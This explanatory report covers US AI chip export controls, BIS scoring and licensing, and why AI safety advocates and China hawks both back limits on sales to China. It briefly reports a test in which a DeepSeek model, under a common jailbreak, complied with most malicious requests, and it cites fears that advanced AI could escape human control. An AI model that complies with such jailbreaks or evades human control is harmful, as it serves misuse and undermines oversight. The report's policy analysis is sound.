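# AI safety advocates and US chip export controls under the second Trump administration

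## The chips, the export rules and the groups in the dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, which do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Both parties in Congress supported the restrictions. Donald Trump's second administration has loosened them, first for a weakened chip and then for a much stronger one, and Congress has been trying to write limits back into law. National security hawks, who backed the controls from the start, have pushed for those limits together with advocacy groups whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, whoever builds it. Chip policy has given those groups common ground with Republicans close to the administration, but it has also drawn objections from within their own movement. In early December 2026 much depends on the annual defense bill, which has not passed. Congressional leaders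 have agreed to attach three chip bills to it.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Using the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the products, billions of times for each word of an answer. Most of these multiplications are independent, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor that does a few at a time. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that these chips are used both for training, which builds a model by processing vast datasets, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users. "Compute" is the usual word for the processing power available for either.

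Nvidia, the California company that leads the market, began by making graphics chips for games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces its shift to AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognize what was in a photograph, and the company redirected its investment toward AI. Its lead now also rests on CUDA, the Nvidia platform on which a generation of programmers learned to write AI software, because moving that software elsewhere takes time and money. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) credits Nvidia's H200 with advantages over the Ascend chips of its Chinese rival Huawei in software, in networking large clusters and in performance per watt, but adds that the gap narrows where Chinese firms tune their systems closely to their own hardware.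 The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, and both its capacity and the specialized memory the chips need are scarce, so a chip sold to China may be one that an American customer is still waiting for.

That memory matters as much as the arithmetic for some kinds of work. The weights sit in memory beside the processor, which has to fetch them before it can multiply. In training, the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to many pieces of data, so arithmetic usually limits the speed, although slow memory will still leave the processor idle part of the time. In inference, a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read through the weights again for each token. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can read them about 57 times a second, so a single user gets roughly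 57 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. Serving many users together lets the chip use each reading for all of them, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, remains a common limit on running models.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022, the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell its two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China, according to The Wire China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules and issues licenses, then issued a public rule that took effect in stages from October 7 (BIS, 2022). The rule covered chipmaking equipment and chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, a second rule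 replaced the old criteria with simpler ones, which ended sales of both chips (Federal Register, 2023). It also applied to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling something close to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the other agencies and the White House refused.

### How BIS scores a chip

The present thresholds rest on a score, total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

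TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

One MacTOPS is a trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, and the formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. In practice, the score is the datasheet figure for trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers the chip multiplies. Including the bit length puts fast, less precise arithmetic on the same scale as slower, more precise arithmetic. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. A data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license for China. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

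Manufacturers' datasheets often give the speed a chip reaches when it can skip zeros in the data ("sparse" matrices), but BIS counts only the speed on dense matrices, where nothing is skipped. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, or about 989 trillion without it. The figures below for the H20, the chip that Nvidia weakened for China, are the commonly reported ones.

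| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | about 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | about 4,800 GB/s |

The H200 scores more than three times the threshold, and the H20 scores a little under half of it. The H200's score is 6.7 times the H20's, which is close to the estimate Tang and Tran cite that the H20 is six times less powerful.

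A TPP below 4,800 would not have been enough to exempt the H20, because BIS also controls weaker data-center chips that pack their performance into a small area. Otherwise, a buyer could combine many small chips into the equivalent of a big one. BIS uses a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters. A chip needs a license for China if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 points too low for the first test. Its silicon measures roughly 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 2.9, too low for the second. Khawam notes that Nvidia designed the chip to stay below these limits.

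Nvidia gave the H20 about 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory sold by itself but exempts memory in the same package as a processor. With the 70-gigabyte model above, an H20 could generate about 57 tokens a second for a single user and an H200 about 69. The H20 was thus poor for training but rather good for inference, so judging it by TPP alone underrates it.

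### How an export license works

The exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. They consider what the item can do, who will receive it, how it will be used, and whether it might reach a military user or a forbidden buyer. The difficulty of getting approval depends on the review policy for that item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they decide on the facts of the application, with no default answer. The administration moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which makes sales possible without guaranteeing any.

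BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows what such a review involves. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that admit the H200 and its competitor from AMD, the MI325X. The applicant must certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and the exports will not take up factory capacity that would have served them;
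- the total sent to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product;
- the chips are not for military or weapons use, and the buyer screens its own customers, including those who rent time on the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

A presumption of denial still applies to applications without these certifications, to any shipment to China from a third country, and to any sale to a Chinese company's data center abroad. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

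Licensing also depends on the staff who run it. The Wire China found that specialist staff left BIS in large numbers in 2025 and that approvals almost stopped, with tens of thousands of applications of all kinds waiting. Exporters still waiting for an answer could not ship, whatever the written policy said. Export controls also leave a gap, because a Chinese firm that rents time on chips in a foreign data center imports nothing. Tang and Tran call this remote access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy the chips.

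### The people and groups

Safety advocates want limits because they fear that advanced AI could escape human control or help people cause mass casualties. The groups most active on chips include Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president is the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, often takes the same side and has compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Khawam points out that companies like his compete with the Chinese firms that would get the chips.

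China hawks' first priority is limiting China's military and technological power. Those making the case from outside government include Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the 2022 controls in the Biden administration. Their leading figures in Congress are Representative Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, both Republicans. The House Select Committee on China has also been active.

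The administration's technology advisers and Nvidia oppose them. David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar when the policy changed, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the same case to Trump in person. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has defended the conditions on H200 sales before Congress. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS, said in an agency statement that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

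Finally, some people who share the safety advocates' fears oppose the alliance. They worry that it intensifies a race between the United States and China, which they consider dangerous in itself, and that it ties their cause to partners with other aims.

The dispute does not follow party lines. In January 2026, the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales.

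### How a chip bill gets into the defense bill

Few bills on contested subjects pass Congress on their own. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy, has passed every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers try to attach other measures to it. The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version. Lawmakers can add a measure during committee drafting, through a floor amendment, or in the negotiations where leaders of both chambers agree on a single text. Both chambers then vote on that text and send it to the president, who cannot reject one provision without vetoing the whole bill.

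Congress has used the NDAA to change export controls before. The 2018 law that gives BIS most of its authority was part of that year's NDAA. Twenty years earlier, Khawam recounts, Congress used the NDAA to take satellite export licensing away from the Commerce Department out of concern about China.

Measures tend to disappear in the last round of negotiations. If a provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, negotiators normally want the consent of that committee's chair, and in the Senate the Banking Committee oversees export controls. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, passed the Senate in 2025 but dropped out of the final text after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. In 2026 the last chair yet to consent was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who leads the Banking Committee. He consented on December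 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Passage in one chamber is therefore weak evidence that a chip measure will become law. Scott's consent is better evidence, though the final text and the votes are still to come.

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issues the diffusion rule, which sorts all countries into three tiers for access to American AI chips.
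- April 2025: The Trump administration stops sales of the H20 to China.
- May 2025: The administration rescinds the diffusion rule.
- July 2025: The administration says that it will allow H20 sales after all.
- August 2025: Nvidia and AMD agree to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from their renewed chip sales to China.
- October 2025: The Senate passes its defense bill with the GAIN AI Act inside. Trump meets the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea.
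- December 2025: On December 8 Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China, with 25 percent going to the government. The final defense bill omits the GAIN AI Act.
- January 15, 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.
- January 21, 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves the AI OVERWATCH Act.
- March 2026: The same committee passes the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes.
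- July 2026: Banks gets the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. Beijing denounces the plan to add three export control measures, according to Vincent Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet while Senate Democrats press Trump on China, as told in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).
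- November 23, 2026: Huang returns as Nvidia's chief executive 11 days after resigning over an alleged espionage scandal, an episode that Andrew Chow (2026), in *6 Questions About Jensen Huang's Stunning Return as Nvidia CEO*, describes.
- December 1, 2026: House lawmakers question Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, by the account of Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.
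- December 3, 2026: Huang concedes to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China, and denies that the company knowingly took part, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Scott backs adding the chip bills to the defense bill.

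## Why AI safety advocates want China to have fewer chips

AI safety advocates came to chip limits through an older idea, compute governance, which holds that a government can control AI most easily through the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea at length. It explains why someone worried about AI would want to regulate chips. But people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control, whoever builds it, have no obvious reason to mind which country the chips are in. The reasons for keeping chips from China in particular are separate, and some hold only if American labs behave in a certain way once they are ahead.

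### Compute as a point of control

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes or steals them, copies cost almost nothing and no government can recall them. The United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, so two users cannot use the same processing power at once, and whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it.

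Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability and add three others. Large training runs are detectable because they use thousands of chips in data centers that draw a lot of power. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one is. The third property is that few firms make advanced AI chips. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics chips when the paper came out. A handful of governments can therefore decide which countries get the chips.

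According to the paper, rules on finished models would not be enough. A copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so inspectors could not find every copy, and criminals or a foreign government that had stolen the weights would ignore the rules. Training a dangerous model, however, requires a computing installation large enough to find.

The same paper lists several limits of controls. Algorithms and hardware improve, so any given capability gets cheaper each year and can eventually be achieved on machines that nobody monitors. Some dangerous specialized models need little compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle and countries a reason to build their own chip industries.

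The theory of compute governance does not single out China. Sastry and colleagues describe export controls as "negative redistribution" of compute and discuss them alongside reporting rules for cloud companies, an international chip registry, caps on chip production, and a joint international AI project. They disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay in the Cairo Review, names compute governance as one of two main sources of the American chip controls. The dates support a weaker claim, because the 2022 rule came out before Sastry and colleagues' paper, which cites it as an existing example. The idea had, however, been in print since at least 2018.

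From this starting point advocates give four reasons for limiting China's chips, often all at once.

### A lead that American labs can spend on safety

An American lab can spend six months testing a model without losing its lead if Chinese labs are two years behind, but not if they are one month behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

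For this to work, a shortage of chips must slow Chinese labs, there must be safety work that can be done in a few extra months, and American developers must use those months to do it, either by choice or because the law requires it.

The third premise is the weakest. American labs also compete with one another, and limiting China's chips doesn't change that. If they use their lead over China to go faster, the argument fails, because they will be rushing as much as before, only further ahead. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives some reason to expect this. He writes that when training gets cheaper, AI companies put the savings straight into smarter models. He is discussing money, but a company that spends all its savings on capability may well use extra time the same way.

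### Fewer developers of dangerous systems

*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by someone who works on the controls, argues that they lower existential risk, meaning the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. According to the essay, this risk is shared by everybody and rises as powerful AI spreads, and export controls slow that spread.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each developer of very powerful AI independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. With n developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 26 percent for six developers and 14 percent for three, so halving the number of developers nearly halves the risk. But if the remaining three hurry, and hurrying doubles each one's chance to 10 percent, the total rises to 27 percent and the benefit disappears. The argument is therefore weaker if labs use their lead to move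 faster, and how much weaker depends on how much haste adds to the danger of each project.

Sastry and colleagues also note that spreading compute across many states could make it harder for them to agree on responsible use. Anthropic is concerned about Chinese developers specifically because, it argues, their safeguards are weaker. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. This is decent evidence about misuse, but much weaker evidence about whether a Chinese lab is more likely than an American one to lose control of a system.

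The essay accepts that the controls reduce existential risk but says the argument for them leaves out who gets to keep the technology. American researchers tend to assume it will be the United States and its allies, and are then surprised when Chinese colleagues who share their fears do not support the controls.

### Keeping powerful AI from an authoritarian state

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and people sometimes refuse. Anthropic argues in its paper that powerful AI could remove that check. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and to the Chinese military's purchases of commercial AI. Amodei goes further in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he fears that AI could enable a state to repress its own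 people permanently and overpower other countries.

This argument does not depend on American labs slowing down. A faster American lab serves the purpose as well as a careful one, perhaps better, so China hawks can adopt the argument without taking a view on whether AI might escape control. It does assume that chips greatly affect what the Chinese state can do. Anthropic's examples give that assumption mixed support, since the surveillance in Xinjiang did not need frontier models. The argument also assumes that democracies are safer holders of the technology, which Amodei accepts only within limits. His list of those who might use AI to seize power puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies second, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He wants a ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda as well as limits on chip exports.

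### Groundwork for verifying an agreement

Some advocates hope the United States and China will eventually agree to restrict the most dangerous AI development. Neither country would trust the other to comply, so each would need a way to verify compliance, and chips are the natural thing to track.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed one of the early designs, modeled on nuclear inspections. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and test whether the recorded runs would have produced the snapshots. Producing countries would track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

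*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also starts with locating the chips. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. A chip could also report its own location by answering signals from servers in known places, with the delay showing its maximum distance from each server. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Most of the methods in the survey still need years of research.

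This thinking is behind several of the policies that safety groups propose. In its *Policy Priorities*, CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports stronger export enforcement, a registry of advanced chips, and hardware that stops a chip from working in a forbidden country. It also wants cooperation with other chip-producing countries to make verification possible. The same tools would catch smugglers, so hawks can support them for their own reasons.

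Verification, however, requires tracking chips and is only an indirect reason to deny them to China. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls help by concentrating compute, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part. But China would have to be one of those governments, and if its data centers ran entirely on Huawei chips, they would have none of the tracking devices built into American chips. Shavit presented verification partly as a way out of export controls, which might become unnecessary if Washington and Beijing could agree on permitted uses and check them. A safety advocate who cares mainly about a future agreement could thus favor selling China chips that report their location.

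Racing ahead would leave less time to finish the engineering, though it would not undo the work already done. Scher and Thiergart also say a treaty might not be needed for a while if strict controls and very good security kept frontier AI inside the United States, where the federal government could regulate it. The earlier difficulty applies here too, because this works only if the government does regulate.

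### How much time a compute lead buys

The case for a lead is about time, but export controls change quantities of chips. A simple formula connects the two. Suppose that the compute behind the most advanced models grows by a factor of k each year, and that the leader has R times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when kᵗ = R. Solving for t gives:

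lead in years = log R / log k

The value of k is uncertain. A common conversion, which the blogger Scott Alexander also uses, treats ten times the compute as worth one to two years, which implies growth of about 3.2 to 10 times a year. The table illustrates the formula for tenfold and twofold advantages, using k = 4 as a working value.

| Compute ratio | k = 3.2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
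| R = 10 | 24 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| R = 2 | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |

The faster AI advances, the fewer months of lead a given compute ratio provides. The formula can also be used to calculate the ratio needed for a given lead. Anthropic's paper sets a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028, which at k = 4 would require between 4 and 16 times China's compute. The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute, or a 21-month lead.

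The real gap has been smaller than this arithmetic suggests. Alexander put the American advantage in total compute at tenfold in 2025, but in May 2026 Anthropic said only that American models were at least several months ahead. Anthropic attributes the narrower gap to smuggling, remote access and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The formula assumes that both sides turn compute into capability equally well and that neither learns from the other's models, so it is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting when China will catch up.

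### Chip policy against safety rules

Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) argues that chip sales could easily make the US lose the AI race to China, while safety rules cost far too little to do so. Opponents of AI regulation often warn that it would lose the US the race, yet some of them favor the chip sales.

He began with the costs of safety regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two most discussed safety bills of that year, mainly ask large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. He guessed from the budgets of two nonprofits that run such tests that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about 0.1 percent of the price of a $25 billion training run. People inside AI labs told him that complexity and delay would bring the true figure to about 1 percent. He added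 another 1 percent for the next round of demands, which would cover outside audits and location checks on chips. Together, these costs would reduce an American model from ten times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times.

For chips, Alexander used projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If Washington also allowed large sales to China of the chip then under discussion, which Alexander called the best on the market for its price, the United States would add about twice as much (1.7 times in the exact projection). These figures cover only the compute added in one year, so they overstate how quickly the balance of total compute would shift. He wrote before Trump approved H200 sales,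 and the twofold figure is not a forecast of that policy.

With k = 4, raising training costs by 2 percent sets a lab back about five days, while going from a tenfold advantage to a twofold one shortens the lead by 14 months.

Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, agreed with most of Alexander's individual points but rejected his conclusion. His main objection was to the 1 to 2 percent figure, which he argued covers the direct cost of compliance work but not the delay for everybody who has to wait for it. Around 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and he thinks the department slows the business by far more than that 2.5 percent. He also doubted Alexander's premise that China is content to follow closely and win on applications. The head of DeepSeek has said that he believes in superintelligence, and Beijing can redirect money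 quickly when it changes its mind. Krishnan listed five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves and how hard it is to align. Four rough settings for each give 1,024 possible futures, and Alexander's argument holds in only some of them.

The objection about friction is a good one, and Alexander partly concedes it when he asks what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10 percent to the cost of training would set American labs back about eight months at k = 4, which could decide a close race. That is still less than the 14 months lost to chip sales. To match that, regulation would have to slow American labs as much as a fivefold rise in training costs. Krishnan also thinks chip embargoes are probably good, even though they help Huawei. The two disagree about safety regulation, but Alexander's conclusion that chip sales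 matter more still holds.

Safety advocates can use the ranking to answer the accusation that they would let China win, and to accuse opponents such as David Sacks of inconsistency. The ranking does not show that a longer lead makes anyone safer. Alexander accepts the race for the sake of argument, but others in the safety movement think the race is the danger.

### Amodei's case, 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei has combined these arguments more publicly than anyone, and the weight he gives each has shifted. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined it. Its rivals would eventually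 be isolated and better off accepting the same bargain. Chip controls in this plan serve to keep democracies ahead of their rivals, and the plan does not call for slowing AI development out of caution.

On January 6, 2025, Amodei and the China hawk Matt Pottinger urged the incoming Trump administration to adopt strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. Later that month DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at lower cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, while AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. He expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, and argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but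 hardly $100 billion. Controls would therefore determine whether only the United States and its allies had such systems, which he called a "unipolar" world, or China had them too, which he called a "bipolar" one. He added that AI can help build better AI, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one, though a lab that used its lead this way would be using it to go faster.

Anthropic took the same position in Senate testimony in December 2025. Speaking for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The next month, five days after BIS opened the way for H200 sales, Amodei called the sales a big mistake in an interview at Davos (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

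*The Adolescence of Technology*, published that same month, contains Amodei's clearest safety argument. He writes that AI cannot be stopped, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. But denying those countries chips would slow them for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully while still comfortably winning. A common legal framework would restrain competition among the democracies' own companies. He thinks the delay can last only a few years, since China will eventually make its own chips. The delay is therefore useful only if powerful AI arrives before then, as he expects. Even if powerful AI took longer, he would still refuse to sell the chips, because he thinks China will build its own industry whatever Washington does and American chips would only help it in the meantime.

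The safety benefit depends on a domestic law as well as on export controls, and Amodei acknowledges that American policymakers have largely rejected both. Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes a favorable scenario for 2028 in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, which means that American labs have not used it to slow down. Anthropic expects a lead of that size to relieve the pressure on labs and improve the prospects for safety talks with Beijing. It asks Washington to close the gaps in the controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI, but none of these measures would require an American lab to slow down.

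## Why China hawks want the same limits, and how the two groups work together

China hawks want the lead itself, so they do not need the weakest premise in the safety argument, which is that American labs would use the lead for testing. They worry about China's military, hackers, police and companies.

### Weapons, hacking and surveillance

Pottinger made the military argument most bluntly in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee a day after the administration released its rule on H200 sales. He compared the sales to giving China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. He named ten military fields in which the chips would help, from nuclear weapons to space warfare, but did not say how much computing any of them needs.

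David Feith, who worked on the National Security Council staff early in Trump's second term, told the Senate Banking Committee that AI allows armed forces to combine intelligence from many sources and strike chosen individuals (*AI and the American Dream*, Feith 2026). His example was Israel's killing of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of their 2025 war. He cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of what AI hacking may become, and he expected similar surprises in biology. He also cited a Reuters report that the server maker Super Micro's customers included two Chinese universities with close ties to the military. Both were already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that face special restrictions on buying American technology.

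Dean Ball, a lead writer of the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, thinks the military rationale for the controls is a "nice lie" that Washington has told itself. After leaving the government, he told The Wire China that the Chinese military would use AI whether or not China could buy the H20, and that the controls are really about ordinary commercial AI. The hawks' own figures give him some support. Feith cited a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China through 2025. If the military wanted 10,000 of them for drones and targeting, it would need only 1.5 percent of that supply, and it would probably get them before other buyers did. Limits on quantity matter more for projects that need enormous amounts of compute, such as training a world-class hacking model and running many copies of it, so the argument from cyber operations is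 stronger than the one from drones.

The hawks and Amodei say nearly the same thing about surveillance. Feith described governments that could use voice recordings, biometric scans, purchases and medical records to track and coerce particular people, with far greater reach than twentieth-century tyrants had. He feared that Beijing would build such a system and then export it. Feith looks to elections, courts and civil liberties to restrain democracies, but Amodei fears misuse by democracies too.

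### Economic primacy

The hawks dispute the commercial case for chip sales, arguing that the sales would cost other American companies more than the sellers would earn. Pottinger told lawmakers that the chips would help subsidized Chinese firms compete with American AI developers and cloud providers, putting hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment at risk. Feith made the same point about the "American AI stack", the administration's term for American chips, cloud services and models sold abroad together. He argued that Chinese companies could use the chips to train better models, build stronger cloud services and sell both to third countries, so American companies could lose share in other markets even as they gained it in China's chip market.

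Lawmakers often combine the economic and military arguments. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called advanced chips "foundational to economic growth and military power" in the committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). Senator Jim Banks included the economic argument in the GAIN AI Act by giving priority to American buyers.

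These arguments depend on the claim that chips are the one important input China lacks. Pottinger conceded that China has excellent engineers, plenty of data and cheap electricity. But he quoted Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, who gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the shortage of compute. Pottinger also used Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

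McGuire puts chipmaking machines ahead of chips. In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that controls on those machines are the most decisive leverage the United States has over Chinese technology. A chip sold to China supplies only its own computing power, whereas a machine can make chips for years. He wants a countrywide ban on equipment capable of advanced production, and he wants Washington to make the Netherlands and Japan match American rules. Safety advocates who hope to verify a future treaty have their own reason to agree, since Chinese-made chips would be harder to track.

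Not every hawk thinks the H200 matters so much. James Mulvenon, a Chinese linguist and military expert, wrote a report that helped persuade the first Trump administration to sanction SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. When Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, Mulvenon told Reuters that Beijing did not intend to depend on Nvidia or other Western technology in the long term, so "these gains will likely be transitory." He did not say whose gains he meant, but the reporters took him to expect a limited effect.

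Pottinger starts from the same premise and reaches a more alarming conclusion. He rejected the idea that China could become "addicted" to American chips, and cited a Chinese industry official who said the purpose of importing technology is to catch up and then perhaps take the lead. He is more alarmed because of what China could do with the chips before it stops buying them. He believes transformational AI abilities are starting to emerge, so even a few years of better chips could have lasting effects. Someone who expects slower progress can agree with him about Beijing's intentions and still think the sale matters little. Safety advocates usually expect fast progress too, which helps explain why they side with Pottinger.

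### Where their aims differ

The two groups agree on limiting chip exports to China but disagree on most related issues. The table shows each group's typical positions, though individuals on both sides disagree with some of them.

| Question | China hawks | Safety advocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast should American labs go? | As fast as they can | Fast enough to stay ahead, with time for safety work |
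| What rules should they face at home? | Few | Safety testing, published safety policies and outside audits |
| Should Gulf states get American chips? | No common position; they favor sales to trusted partners | Wary of large data centers in undemocratic countries |
| Should Washington negotiate with Beijing about AI? | Wary of trading controls away | Many want talks on safety |
| What should happen once the lead is secure? | Keep it and extend it | Use it to proceed carefully or negotiate limits |

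Pottinger said that China's rulers were welcome to spend hundreds of billions of dollars "only to stay in second place", and Feith wants to turn the compute advantage into a durable strategy. Neither said how far ahead the United States would need to be. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said something similar in September 2022: staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and the country needed "as large of a lead as possible." If safety advocates ever ask American labs to let that lead shrink so they can work more cautiously, they will be asking the hawks to give up what they joined the alliance to get.

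The two groups already disagree about domestic regulation. Feith told senators that export controls are compatible with light-touch rules at home, because free enterprise had never required the United States to sell its most sensitive technology to hostile powers. A Republican can therefore vote for every chip bill and against every safety bill without contradiction, so passing chip controls may do nothing to advance the domestic law that Amodei's safety argument depends on.

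There is less evidence on the Gulf. Feith praised the AI OVERWATCH Act partly because it would speed up exports to allies and trusted partners, but he did not say whether those should include Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. He also named the Middle East among the places where Chinese companies rent American chips remotely. A hawk could support Gulf sales to keep Huawei out or oppose them for fear that the chips would be diverted to China. Amodei has a different objection, which would remain even if no chips reached China. He lists undemocratic countries with large data centers among those who might use AI to seize power.

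Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Brad Carson's group, applauded reports that Washington and Beijing would discuss AI safety. Feith gave no view on such talks in his testimony, but he described an episode that shows why hawks might distrust them. He recalled that in 2025, after Beijing threatened to retaliate, the administration shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List. Hawks fear that negotiators will trade the controls for something else.

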